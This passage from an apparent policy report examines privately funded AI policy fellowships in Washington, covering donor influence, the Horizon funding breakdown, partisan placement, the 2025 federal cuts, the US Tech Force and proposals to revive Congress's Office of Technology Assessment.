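Critics have since paid more attention to Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, reported that the company's allies back organizations that warn about AI's possible harms. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, named the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as an example. Tarbell came out of the same charity as the Talos Fellowship, gets some of its funding from Moskovitz's philanthropy, and has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company.

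It is reasonable to ask who pays for reporting on AI, but journalism fellows cannot draft bills, and editors decide what to publish. Critics could test for bias by comparing Tarbell fellows' articles about Anthropic with those of other reporters at the same outlets. The word "allies" also groups people who own part of the company, and so gain when its share price rises, with people who share its views on risk but have no financial stake in it.

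Moskovitz's investment could matter far more now than it did in 2023. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If he or his foundations still hold 0.1% of the company, that stake is worth about $1.5 billion, roughly fifty times the grants that public filings record for Horizon from 2022 to 2024.

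However, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The center also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million in late 2022. The statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy's money reliably buys support for Anthropic, though one old grant is not conclusive evidence.

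### RAND and Eric Schmidt

In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. That September, he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. RAND said that it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in the company.

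In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the proposal was not final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

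That October, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The action was presumably Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. His remark is unusually direct evidence that RAND had influence, although a chief executive speaking to his own staff may exaggerate.

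The news reporting is not evidence that Open Philanthropy determined RAND's advice. Showing that would require evidence that the foundation had asked for particular recommendations, or that RAND had buried findings the foundation disliked. The reporting also provides little information about fellowships, because although Horizon had placed fellows at RAND, neither news outlet connected any of them to the executive order or to Alstott's proposal.

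An earlier dispute concerned Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose philanthropy had helped pay for staff in the White House science office. Venkatasubramanian said Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" by funding people in various parts of Washington. The methods were similar, since in both cases a donor who had made his money in technology was paying for people who advised the government on it. But the White House science office is small and advises the president, so a few extra people there may matter more than a few spread across Congress. People on assignment there also face stricter ethics rules than outside-funded fellows in the House.

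### Four routes of influence

A funder could use a fellowship to influence policy by affecting who becomes a fellow, what fellows learn, what they do at work, or which jobs they hope to get next. Critics tend to combine these into one accusation, but each requires different evidence.

The strongest evidence concerns the choice of fellows. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, that language no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship, and Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening for beliefs about long-term AI risks.

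Even without screening, the way a program advertises can affect who applies. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advertised Horizon's 2024 fellowship, and an effective altruism website lists the program under "global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits through university careers offices, such as Binghamton University's, which should bring in people with other interests. To test for bias in selection, an outside researcher could ask every applicant the same policy questions, hide the answers from the selectors, and compare the answers of accepted and rejected applicants with similar application scores. No program seems to have published such a comparison.

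There is less evidence about training. Horizon could publish its reading lists and guest speakers, and survey fellows' policy views before and after the ten weeks of training. A large shift towards Open Philanthropy's priorities would support the critics, especially if the views of a similar group without the training did not shift. The 2022 survey of existential-risk fellowships found some change in participants' views over a summer, but those fellows were researching the risks, while Horizon mainly teaches how government works.

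A funder can direct a fellow's work only if someone tells the fellow what to do or supplies text for a bill. Neither Politico nor the Examiner produced emails or drafts showing that this happened. Horizon stays in touch with fellows during placements, but Zwetsloot described this contact to The Chronicle of Philanthropy as occasional professional support and career guidance. The lack of emails or drafts answers only part of the critics' case, because a funder may not need to give instructions if the program has chosen people who already agree with the funder.

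The hope of a later job is the hardest of these influences to detect. A fellow who wants to work at a think tank may avoid criticizing the foundation that funds it. Open Philanthropy has funded several likely employers, including RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's CSET, and gave CSET $97 million between the center's launch and 2021. Horizon also uses the prospect of later jobs to attract applicants, telling them the fellowship is usually only the beginning of their contribution to technology policy.

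Fellows who want to stay in government probably have more reason to please their supervisors than the donor. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and both fellows in the Examiner's export-control examples got offers to stay in government. Researchers could look for donor influence by checking whether fellows who later joined organizations funded by Open Philanthropy had criticized the funder's priorities less often than other fellows. They would still have to work out whether ambition had kept those fellows quiet or whether they already agreed with the priorities.

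### Do the safeguards work?

Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. The rule would stop a chip company from paying for a fellow to work against export controls, if the company revealed its purpose, but it would still allow money from a foundation that never asks for a particular law but expects people who care about catastrophic risks to support the laws it likes. An outside auditor could at least check how Horizon applies the rule and whether it has ever turned down a donor.

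Horizon also says it takes no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). That rules out a grant from Anthropic, but not one from an investor or employee who owns Anthropic shares.

Supervision by the host is a better protection because elected members and senior staff decide what goes into a bill. It works less well when the supervisor knows little about AI, which is often why the office wanted a fellow. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff often come to him because their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. A fellow in such an office may have a lot of freedom.

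An office that refuses fellows is still exposed to outside influence. Transformer reports that when Congress lacks technical knowledge, companies supply it through briefings. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. A fellow who can spot a misleading claim in a briefing may reduce the companies' influence, even if the fellow's donor has interests of its own. Permanent experts would not depend on private donors, but few offices have such experts.

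Recusal, or staying out of a matter because of a conflict of interest, would help most in narrow cases. If Stretton's rule covered every subject on which Open Philanthropy has policy interests, Horizon's AI fellows could hardly work on AI. A narrower rule could keep a fellow away from decisions that would clearly benefit a company in which a major donor holds shares, or keep a fellow who has just left OpenAI away from a bill on licensing OpenAI's products. Blumenthal's office could have answered much of the criticism by announcing such a rule, but it would not discuss the fellow's role.

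Nobody can apply that rule without knowing who the donors are. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, lists the amount and date of every active contribution of $10,000 or more and updates the list every month. Donors can ask to be anonymous, and one who gave $500,000 did. Brookings' *Donor guidelines* rule out anonymity for companies and governments and discourage it for everyone else. Horizon could go further than either by telling each host which donors paid for its fellow.

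No current breakdown of Horizon's funding seems to be public. The nearest substitute is Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles grants from US tax filings for 2022 to 2024.

| Funder | Amount, 2022–24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, a foundation run by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
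| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Seven others | $0.9 million | 3% |

Good Ventures is the largest named funder, but more than half of the money came through the three organizations below it in the table. They manage donor-advised funds, which let donors pay money in and later recommend where it goes. The public filing lists the fund's manager rather than the donor. Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations gave nearly 40% of the total, including a small grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, but their real share could be much higher. The Silicon Valley grant dates from 2022, when Open Philanthropy was launching Horizon, so some of that money may have been theirs.

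Outsiders cannot tell whether Horizon had become less dependent on Good Ventures by 2024. Grantable lists no grant from Good Ventures that year, but about 97% of the recorded grants came through donor-advised funds. Having many donors does little to limit a funder's influence if one or two provide most of the money. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of two other supporters named in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, gave $25,000 over two years, less than 0.1% of the total.

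Dividing a grant by Horizon's income for a year is also an unreliable way to calculate a funder's share. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives Horizon's 2023 revenue as $4.35 million, but Grantable lists the $11.8 million from Good Ventures under the same year, which would be 272% of that revenue. Horizon probably recorded the grant in a different year.

Varied funding would protect the field better if the programs had different backers. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These sums are small, at least for AAAS, and may have paid for useful work. But a senator who takes fellows from both Horizon and TechCongress to get independent advice may be relying partly on the same donors for both.

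## Partisan balance and changes of government

Horizon answers its critics partly by claiming to be neutral. It says that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows hold varied views, and it places fellows with both parties. Any one of these can be true of a program without the others being true.

### What neutrality can mean

A program can stay out of policy disputes by endorsing no bill or rule. It can also serve both Republicans and Democrats, or choose fellows who disagree about what governments should do.

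Suppose a program takes no policy positions and places ten fellows with each party, but all 20 favor strict limits on chip exports. Every office would then get much the same advice. A think tank that campaigns against new AI rules could provide more varied advice by recruiting fellows who disagree with it and with each other.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, runs an evening course for congressional staff on subjects such as AI and energy. The institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* presents R Street's perspective, which it calls balanced, as a reason to take part. Even if R Street gave half the places to each party's staff, the course would still teach that perspective.

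Outsiders can check a program's positions by reading what it publishes, and its partisan balance by counting the hosts from each party. The range of fellows' views is harder to check without surveying them.

### Placements by party

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but did not say which years the count covered.

TechCongress's list for 2026 leans slightly the other way. The table counts majority staff on House committees as Republican and minority staff as Democratic, because Republicans controlled the House that year. TechCongress does not say which side of the Appropriations Committee its fellow works for.

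| Host | Republican | Democratic | Side not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator's office | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| House member's office | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| House committee | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Neither split is good evidence of favoritism. If a coin toss had assigned each of the 15 Horizon fellows to a party, the split would be at least as uneven as nine to six about 61% of the time. Both programs also let hosts and fellows choose each other, so a lopsided year could happen because more offices in one party asked for help.

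Fellows in Democratic and Republican offices differ more in what they work on than in number. Five of the eight TechCongress fellows in Democratic offices have privacy in their job descriptions, compared with none of the six in Republican offices. Export controls, semiconductors and national security appear only in the descriptions for Republican offices. This fits the programs' claim that hosts decide what fellows work on. A program can therefore place similar numbers of fellows with each party but give them different kinds of expertise.

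### An openly conservative fellowship

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the think tank where Samuel Hammond works, openly aims its fellowship at conservatives. FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* describes an eight-week, part-time course in Washington for policy professionals, with 20 places in the summer of 2026. Participants keep their jobs. They attend a weekly lunch or dinner session and a weekend retreat, get a mentor and write a two-page policy memo. FAI pays for meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend, which government employees may need permission to accept.

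The course covers AI basics, defense, energy, competition with China, the labor market, and AI's effects on children and the family. One of its guiding questions is what a conservative vision for AI policy looks like, and FAI wants participants to learn to develop policies "rooted in conservative principles". Bias does not get its own topic, as energy and competition with China do. Privacy and copyright come up in the discussion questions.

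The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) held the first edition in the summer of 2025, when it lasted six weeks. FAI is now recruiting for the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which has the same length, stipend and topics and is probably the same program under a new name. The winter 2027 call asks for people who can engage seriously with competing perspectives. The speakers and experts it names include a National Security Council official and the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the government and has a commercial interest in some of the policies under discussion.

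Hammond told Transformer that there was "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". He also mentors at MATS, the mainly technical AI safety program. His team's suggested projects there include developing conservative and center-right AI talent and placing it quickly, according to MATS's *FAI AI Team*.

Hammond talks to many congressional offices and may well be right, but he gave Transformer no figures, and his employer runs the program meant to help. The fellowship also does little about a lack of technical talent in the strict sense, since it requires no technical background and takes only two to four hours a week for eight weeks (16 to 32 hours in total), plus the retreat. A legislative assistant can learn enough in that time to follow a briefing on chips, but not enough to work as an engineer.

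FAI names 38 people from the first two cohorts. Fifteen of them work in Congress, six for committees and nine for individual members, all of whom are Republicans. Others work at the Heritage Foundation, the State Department, the Army and Palantir. Since participants keep their jobs, the list mostly shows whom FAI reached rather than what jobs the fellowship led to.

### What FAI does with Horizon

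FAI and Horizon run a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering a career in AI policy. The 2026 workshop ran from August 21 to 23, and the hosts paid for travel and accommodation. According to Harvard Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, which reproduces the call, the program covered export controls, research funding, cybersecurity, jobs, free speech and child protection. Past participants have included engineers, doctoral students, military personnel and lawyers.

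The 2025 workshop had 42 participants, and nearly 90% of attendees reported being more excited about a policy career after it. Like most such surveys, this one measured enthusiasm at the end of the weekend. According to the call, many participants also later joined Horizon's fellowship, its Career Accelerator or FAI's conservative fellowship, but it gives no numbers.

The partnership gives Horizon access to conservatives who might distrust a program launched by Open Philanthropy, and gives FAI access to technologists who have not yet picked a side. But it does not make the workshop balanced. The call names four think tanks where earlier participants now work, and three of them (the American Enterprise Institute, Heritage and FAI itself) are on the right. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, so people seeking influence had good reason to join right-leaning think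 tanks. A similar workshop with a center-left partner would make Horizon's claim to serve both parties more convincing.

FAI also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which is for policymakers more senior than the fellows. According to Transformer, the network offers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. On the trips, officials can question the people who build the models, but the companies can also make their case to people who may soon regulate them. A trip's usefulness therefore depends on who else the group meets.

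### Should programs pick a side?

An openly conservative program has some advantages. A Republican staffer may be more willing to ask basic questions among political allies, and may trust an explanation of AI risk more if it comes from someone who shares their views on the role of government. The program is also easier to assess than one that calls itself neutral but recruits mostly from one community, because employers and journalists know its viewpoint and can allow for it.

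Democrats have started a comparable effort, the American Innovation Policy Forum, although it is not a fellowship. According to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026), the forum aims to define a center-left view of AI before the 2028 election. It plans to hold listening sessions around the country and take people's concerns back to Washington.

One argument for nonpartisan programs is that many bills in Congress need votes from both parties, and some have sponsors from both. For example, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act together in June 2026. Someone who has only discussed AI with allies may be poorly prepared to negotiate a bill like that. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that it helps to have a broker who can tell legislators what others are leaving out. A fellow can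 hardly do this for an office that sees them as an opponent.

The strongest reason for keeping placement programs nonpartisan is that they supply staff. FAI teaches people who already have jobs, so its course doesn't add staff to Republican offices. If Horizon sent all its congressional fellows to one party, its donors would be paying for extra staff on one side of negotiations in Congress. An openly partisan course therefore seems much easier to defend than a placement program that serves only one party.

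### The federal cuts of 2025

Events in 2025 showed that fellowships inside the executive branch depend heavily on the president. The Presidential Management Fellows Program, which President Carter created in 1977, had survived every change of government since. On February 19, 2025, President Trump ordered the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to start withdrawing the program's regulations and to terminate it promptly (Federal Register, 2025).

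A month later, the Presidential Management Fellows Program announced in *Termination of the PMF Program* (2025) that its shutdown was under way. By then, agencies had dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). One, a housing advocate, lost her job just before buying her first home. Experts quoted in Government Executive's *‘Salting the earth’* (2025) thought the administration wanted to make the federal bureaucracy impossible to rebuild.

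Those fellows were on the government's payroll. If a nonprofit pays a fellow's salary, a president cannot save money by cutting it, but an agency can still end the assignment. Outside funding therefore protects the fellow's income better than it protects the placement.

The AAAS fellowships, which place most of their fellows in agencies, shrank by 47% in a year. AAAS reports 281 fellows for 2024–25, and its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 for 2025–26, of whom 102 were to serve in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. AAAS does not explain the drop. It warns that class size changes in the first few months, partly because some fellows are waiting for security clearances, but that is unlikely to account for a difference this large.

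The federal cuts are an obvious possible cause. USAID, once a major host of AAAS fellows, is missing from the agencies in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* for 2026–27. Agencies still on the list have lost staff who might have supervised fellows. NASA's workforce, for example, had fallen 24% by January 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*). But fewer scientists may also have applied, or sponsors may have paid for fewer places, and the published figures can't be used to separate these causes.

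AAAS has also placed six of the 148 fellows outside the federal government, through a pilot program that sends scientists to nonprofits, companies and think tanks. Another six joined an AI cohort in Congress, where fellows do not depend on executive agencies for a placement.

### The US Tech Force

Ten months after ending the management fellowships, the administration began recruiting technologists again. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program to modernize the federal government. The program is meant to hire about 1,000 fellows a year, particularly people early in their careers, for terms of one to two years, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Fellows should have skills in software, AI, cybersecurity, data analysis or technical project management.

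Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives Tech Force salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, roughly the range between what Horizon pays its standard and senior fellows. OPM aimed to make the first 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, which would replace only a small part of the more than 300,000 employees the government lost in 2025. Tech Force jobs also differ from the management fellowships, which were open to people with graduate degrees in any subject.

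Companies participating in the Tech Force, including xAI, train and mentor the fellows and have promised to consider them for jobs afterwards, according to Fortune (2025). Some will also lend experienced managers, who become full-time government employees and must follow federal ethics rules but do not have to sell their shares. An engineering manager could therefore own stock in an AI company while working for an agency that buys its products. The ban on taking part in decisions that affect one's own finances should cover the clearest conflicts if the agency enforces it.

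The government, rather than a foundation, pays Tech Force fellows, but they still depend on an administration that wants the program, as the management fellows did. A later president could keep, rename or end the Tech Force.

### After the elections of November 2026

Control of Congress is also about to change. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans* (2026). By November 22 they had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They take control of the House on January 3, 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026).

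No fellowship program seems to have reported gaining or losing a placement because of the election result. Under the rules of Congress, however, the majority party chairs the committees and controls most of their staff positions. Among TechCongress's 2026 hosts, the Republican staffs of the Foreign Affairs and China committees will move into the minority, and the Democratic staffs of Oversight and Judiciary will move into the majority. A program that works with both parties will still have contacts in whichever party is hiring.

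FAI's alumni are more exposed to changes in party control. Three of them work for the Senate Commerce Committee, presumably for the Republicans, who will probably have fewer staff jobs from January. Those in the executive branch are safer for now because Trump remains president.

TechCongress's 2027 fellows start in January, as committees reorganize and new members hire their first staff. New offices may welcome free help, but their managers may not yet know what work to give a fellow. A Horizon fellow who started a one-year placement in the summer of 2026 will be about halfway through by then. If that fellow works for a member who lost, as Representative Virginia Foxx did in North Carolina, the office will close and the fellow will need a new placement.

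Committee fellows who stay may spend more of 2027 on investigations than on drafting laws, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas but Trump can still veto their bills.

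## Fellows compared with permanent expert staff

A congressional fellow can lose a placement when the host loses an election. An expert office that serves both parties should be more stable. Congress created such an office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. Several people now want Congress to rebuild OTA, or at least to hire its own AI experts and rely less on fellows paid by outsiders.

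Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, partly agrees. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowship programs "are not a long-term solution by themselves".

### What OTA did

In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often got expert advice from the same scientists who would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists his complaint among several that led to the office's creation. Lawmakers who get briefings on AI from AI companies have a similar problem.

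A board of six senators and six House members, half from each party, oversaw OTA. Committee chairs could request studies, and the board or the director could start them. OTA produced about 750 reports and other publications. Its main reports set out the options but did not recommend one. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade, but OTA also used many contractors. The American Institute of Physics counted 190 employees in 1995, possibly because it included contractors.

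The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* gives a good example of OTA's work. In 1980, Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace a bomb. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and wouldn't work. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised concerns about safety and cost. Congress dropped the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but only after hearing from experts with no commercial interest in the decision.

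### Why Congress closed it

After the 1994 elections, the new Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, praised the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but said other agencies did the same work. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, proposed moving most of OTA's staff to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. Congress did not adopt his plan. The head of the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which was facing severe cuts itself, called taking on OTA's work "not too feasible", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

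A fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation gives a more political explanation, which is that Republicans mainly wanted the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere in government. OTA was an easy target. John Gibbons, its director for 14 years, said in a 1995 article reproduced in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." A fellow, by contrast, works for one office, which will notice if the fellow leaves.

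Congress never repealed the 1972 law. It could reopen OTA by giving it money and appointing a board.

### GAO and CRS today

GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, published its first technology assessment in 2002, on the use of biometrics at the border. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer. The team includes scientists, engineers and policy analysts. By March 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it had given Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

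*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO has finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles and cover subjects such as medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and how developers train generative models.

As of 2020, no law specifically assigned GAO to assess technology, and Congress had set out what it wanted mainly in reports attached to spending bills. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill that would write GAO's technology assessment team into law, but the bill was still available for members to introduce.

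CRS answers research questions from members and their staff and summarizes bills. It has a backlog of summaries, which it tried to clear with AI. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. Some of those models were probably much weaker than the best models of 2026. CRS's director asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers.

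GAO and CRS serve all of Congress, while a fellow helps one office decide what to do. The nearest permanent equivalent to a fellow would be a technical adviser on a committee's own staff. In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended a new office to help committees recruit such advisers, as well as more capacity at GAO and CRS. It found that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015.

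### Proposals made in 2026

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked in Transformer's article why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". He still sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He called GAO's team "better than nothing", but not a full replacement for OTA. He doesn't expect a permanent office to attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks its staff could know far more than the average legislator.

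Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a new OTA would cost closer to $100 million a year than $45 million, which is what its old budget is worth today. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which he says gave lawmakers a source of information other than the industry. Six of the largest technology companies now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. According to The New Republic's article, Congress already gets plenty of advice and mainly needs help working out which of it is true.

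On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the draft Great American AI Act, is a co-sponsor. The office would answer any member's request for technical help within 14 days, but major studies would need approval from a bipartisan board, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The office could also appoint outside scientists and engineers for up to a year, so even the permanent office would use something like fellows, although Congress would choose them and set rules against conflicts of interest.

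The bill does not specify any funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent request at $6 million, which the House approved in 2019 but the final budget left out. Takano will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but rivalry between committees may get in the way of new institutions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. They might be less worried by an expert office, since it could not write bills.

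Harvard's Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* prefers to have both a stronger GAO team and a new OTA, with different specialties.

### What a year of expertise costs

A standard Horizon fellow costs $150,000 a year, plus recruitment, training and matching. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the class of 2022, or about $200,000 for each of its 15 fellows. If $125,000 of that paid for a year's salary and benefits, the other $75,000 went to running the program. GAO's request for 2027 includes $743 million for 3,190 staff, or about $233,000 each.

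The table assumes that everyone needs three months to become useful, that pay stays constant and that Horizon spends the $75,000 only once per fellow. It leaves out the cost of offices and computers.

| Expert | Total cost | Useful time | Cost per useful year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow, one year | $225,000 | 9 months | $300,000 |
| Horizon fellow, two years with the same host | $375,000 | 21 months | $214,000 |
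| GAO employee, five years | $1,164,000 | 57 months | $245,000 |

A fellow therefore costs more than a GAO employee for one year but less for two. These figures are very rough. GAO's average includes auditors and managers, and an AI specialist might cost more. The $75,000 could be too high, because Horizon's first class may have had unusually high start-up costs and some of its fellows may have served for longer than a year.

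A congressional host pays nothing for a fellow, while Congress pays the full cost of a GAO employee. This makes fellows attractive to Congress even when they cost more overall for the same work.

Based on the same budget request, GAO costs about $284,000 per employee, including buildings and equipment. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 21 people at a new OTA, and a staff of 190 would cost about $54 million. Graves's proposed $100 million therefore implies a larger office or higher pay.

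### Speed and independence

An office that already has a fellow can get an answer the same afternoon. OTA's full reports could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had made its decision, though its briefings and testimony were quicker. A permanent body can also publish fairly fast. Germany's equivalent of OTA helped its parliament publish a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. An office that wants a Horizon fellow but doesn't have one may have to wait most of a year.

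Permanent staff depend on the politicians who set their budget rather than on private donors, whose possible influence is the main objection to fellowships. But a public salary doesn't protect them from accusations of bias. In 1984, OTA published a critical study of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control in general but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. Representative Rush Holt later defended the study, saying OTA had recognized and reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

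To limit such suspicions, Takano's bill would require the board to balance major studies between the parties as far as practicable, and the director to report each year how many requests came from each party. Fellowship programs could easily publish a similar count of their hosts by party.

### Memory and accountability

At a hearing in November 2001, after anthrax letters had killed several people, lawmakers cited OTA's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction. OTA had been closed for six years, but anyone could still read its work. By contrast, a fellow's memo usually stays in one office's files, and the next member to hold the seat may never see it.

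Permanent agencies can also lose institutional knowledge. GAO's 2027 request would leave it with 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. An earlier budget proposal put about 2,200 of its jobs at risk, including its technology assessment work, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* by CSRL, an advocacy group that wants OTA back. The threat has eased for now. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reports that GAO would get nearly 6% more funding in 2027.

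An elected member can correct or dismiss a fellow at any time, so fellows are accountable to their hosts. They are less accountable to everyone else, because outsiders rarely see what they write. Heritage, by contrast, could attack OTA's missile study in detail because Heritage could read the study. GAO also has to defend its budget at public hearings, while a fellowship program mainly has to satisfy its donors.

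### Do fellowships build permanent capacity?

The best evidence that fellowships add lasting expertise is that 35 TechCongress fellows have become full-time congressional staff and that the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow. But these hires do so only if the office created a new post or would otherwise have hired someone who knew less about technology. The number of hires does not show how often either happened.

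Free fellows are an unconvincing explanation for the loss of OTA, though critics could argue that they let Congress put off paying for its own experts. AAAS began its fellowships in 1973, so fellows and OTA coexisted for over twenty years. Congress then went two decades without OTA before TechCongress placed its first fellows. GAO's technology team more than doubled while the AI fellowships were growing. Kosar's simpler explanation is that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to ask for more.

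The argument is more plausible for a single office. A member with a fixed budget who gets a free technologist every year has little reason to give up another post to hire a permanent one. If an office takes one fellow after another and never creates a technology job, its fellows are probably taking the place of permanent staff.

Horizon may already have the information for a better test. Most of its fellows get several offers, so some offices that want a fellow don't get one. A researcher could compare how many technical staff, excluding current fellows, those offices and the host offices employ two years later. If the hosts had more, fellowships would probably be building capacity, but if they had fewer, that would support the critics. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

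The evidence for permanent experts is also limited. In a 1990 survey, half of the congressional staff who responded found the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) very useful and none found it "not useful", according to The New Republic, which doesn't say how many replied. The Foundation for American Innovation credits one OTA study, of the Social Security Administration's computer plans, with $368 million in savings. That is almost 17 times OTA's final annual budget, but the officials who acted on the study deserve some of the credit.
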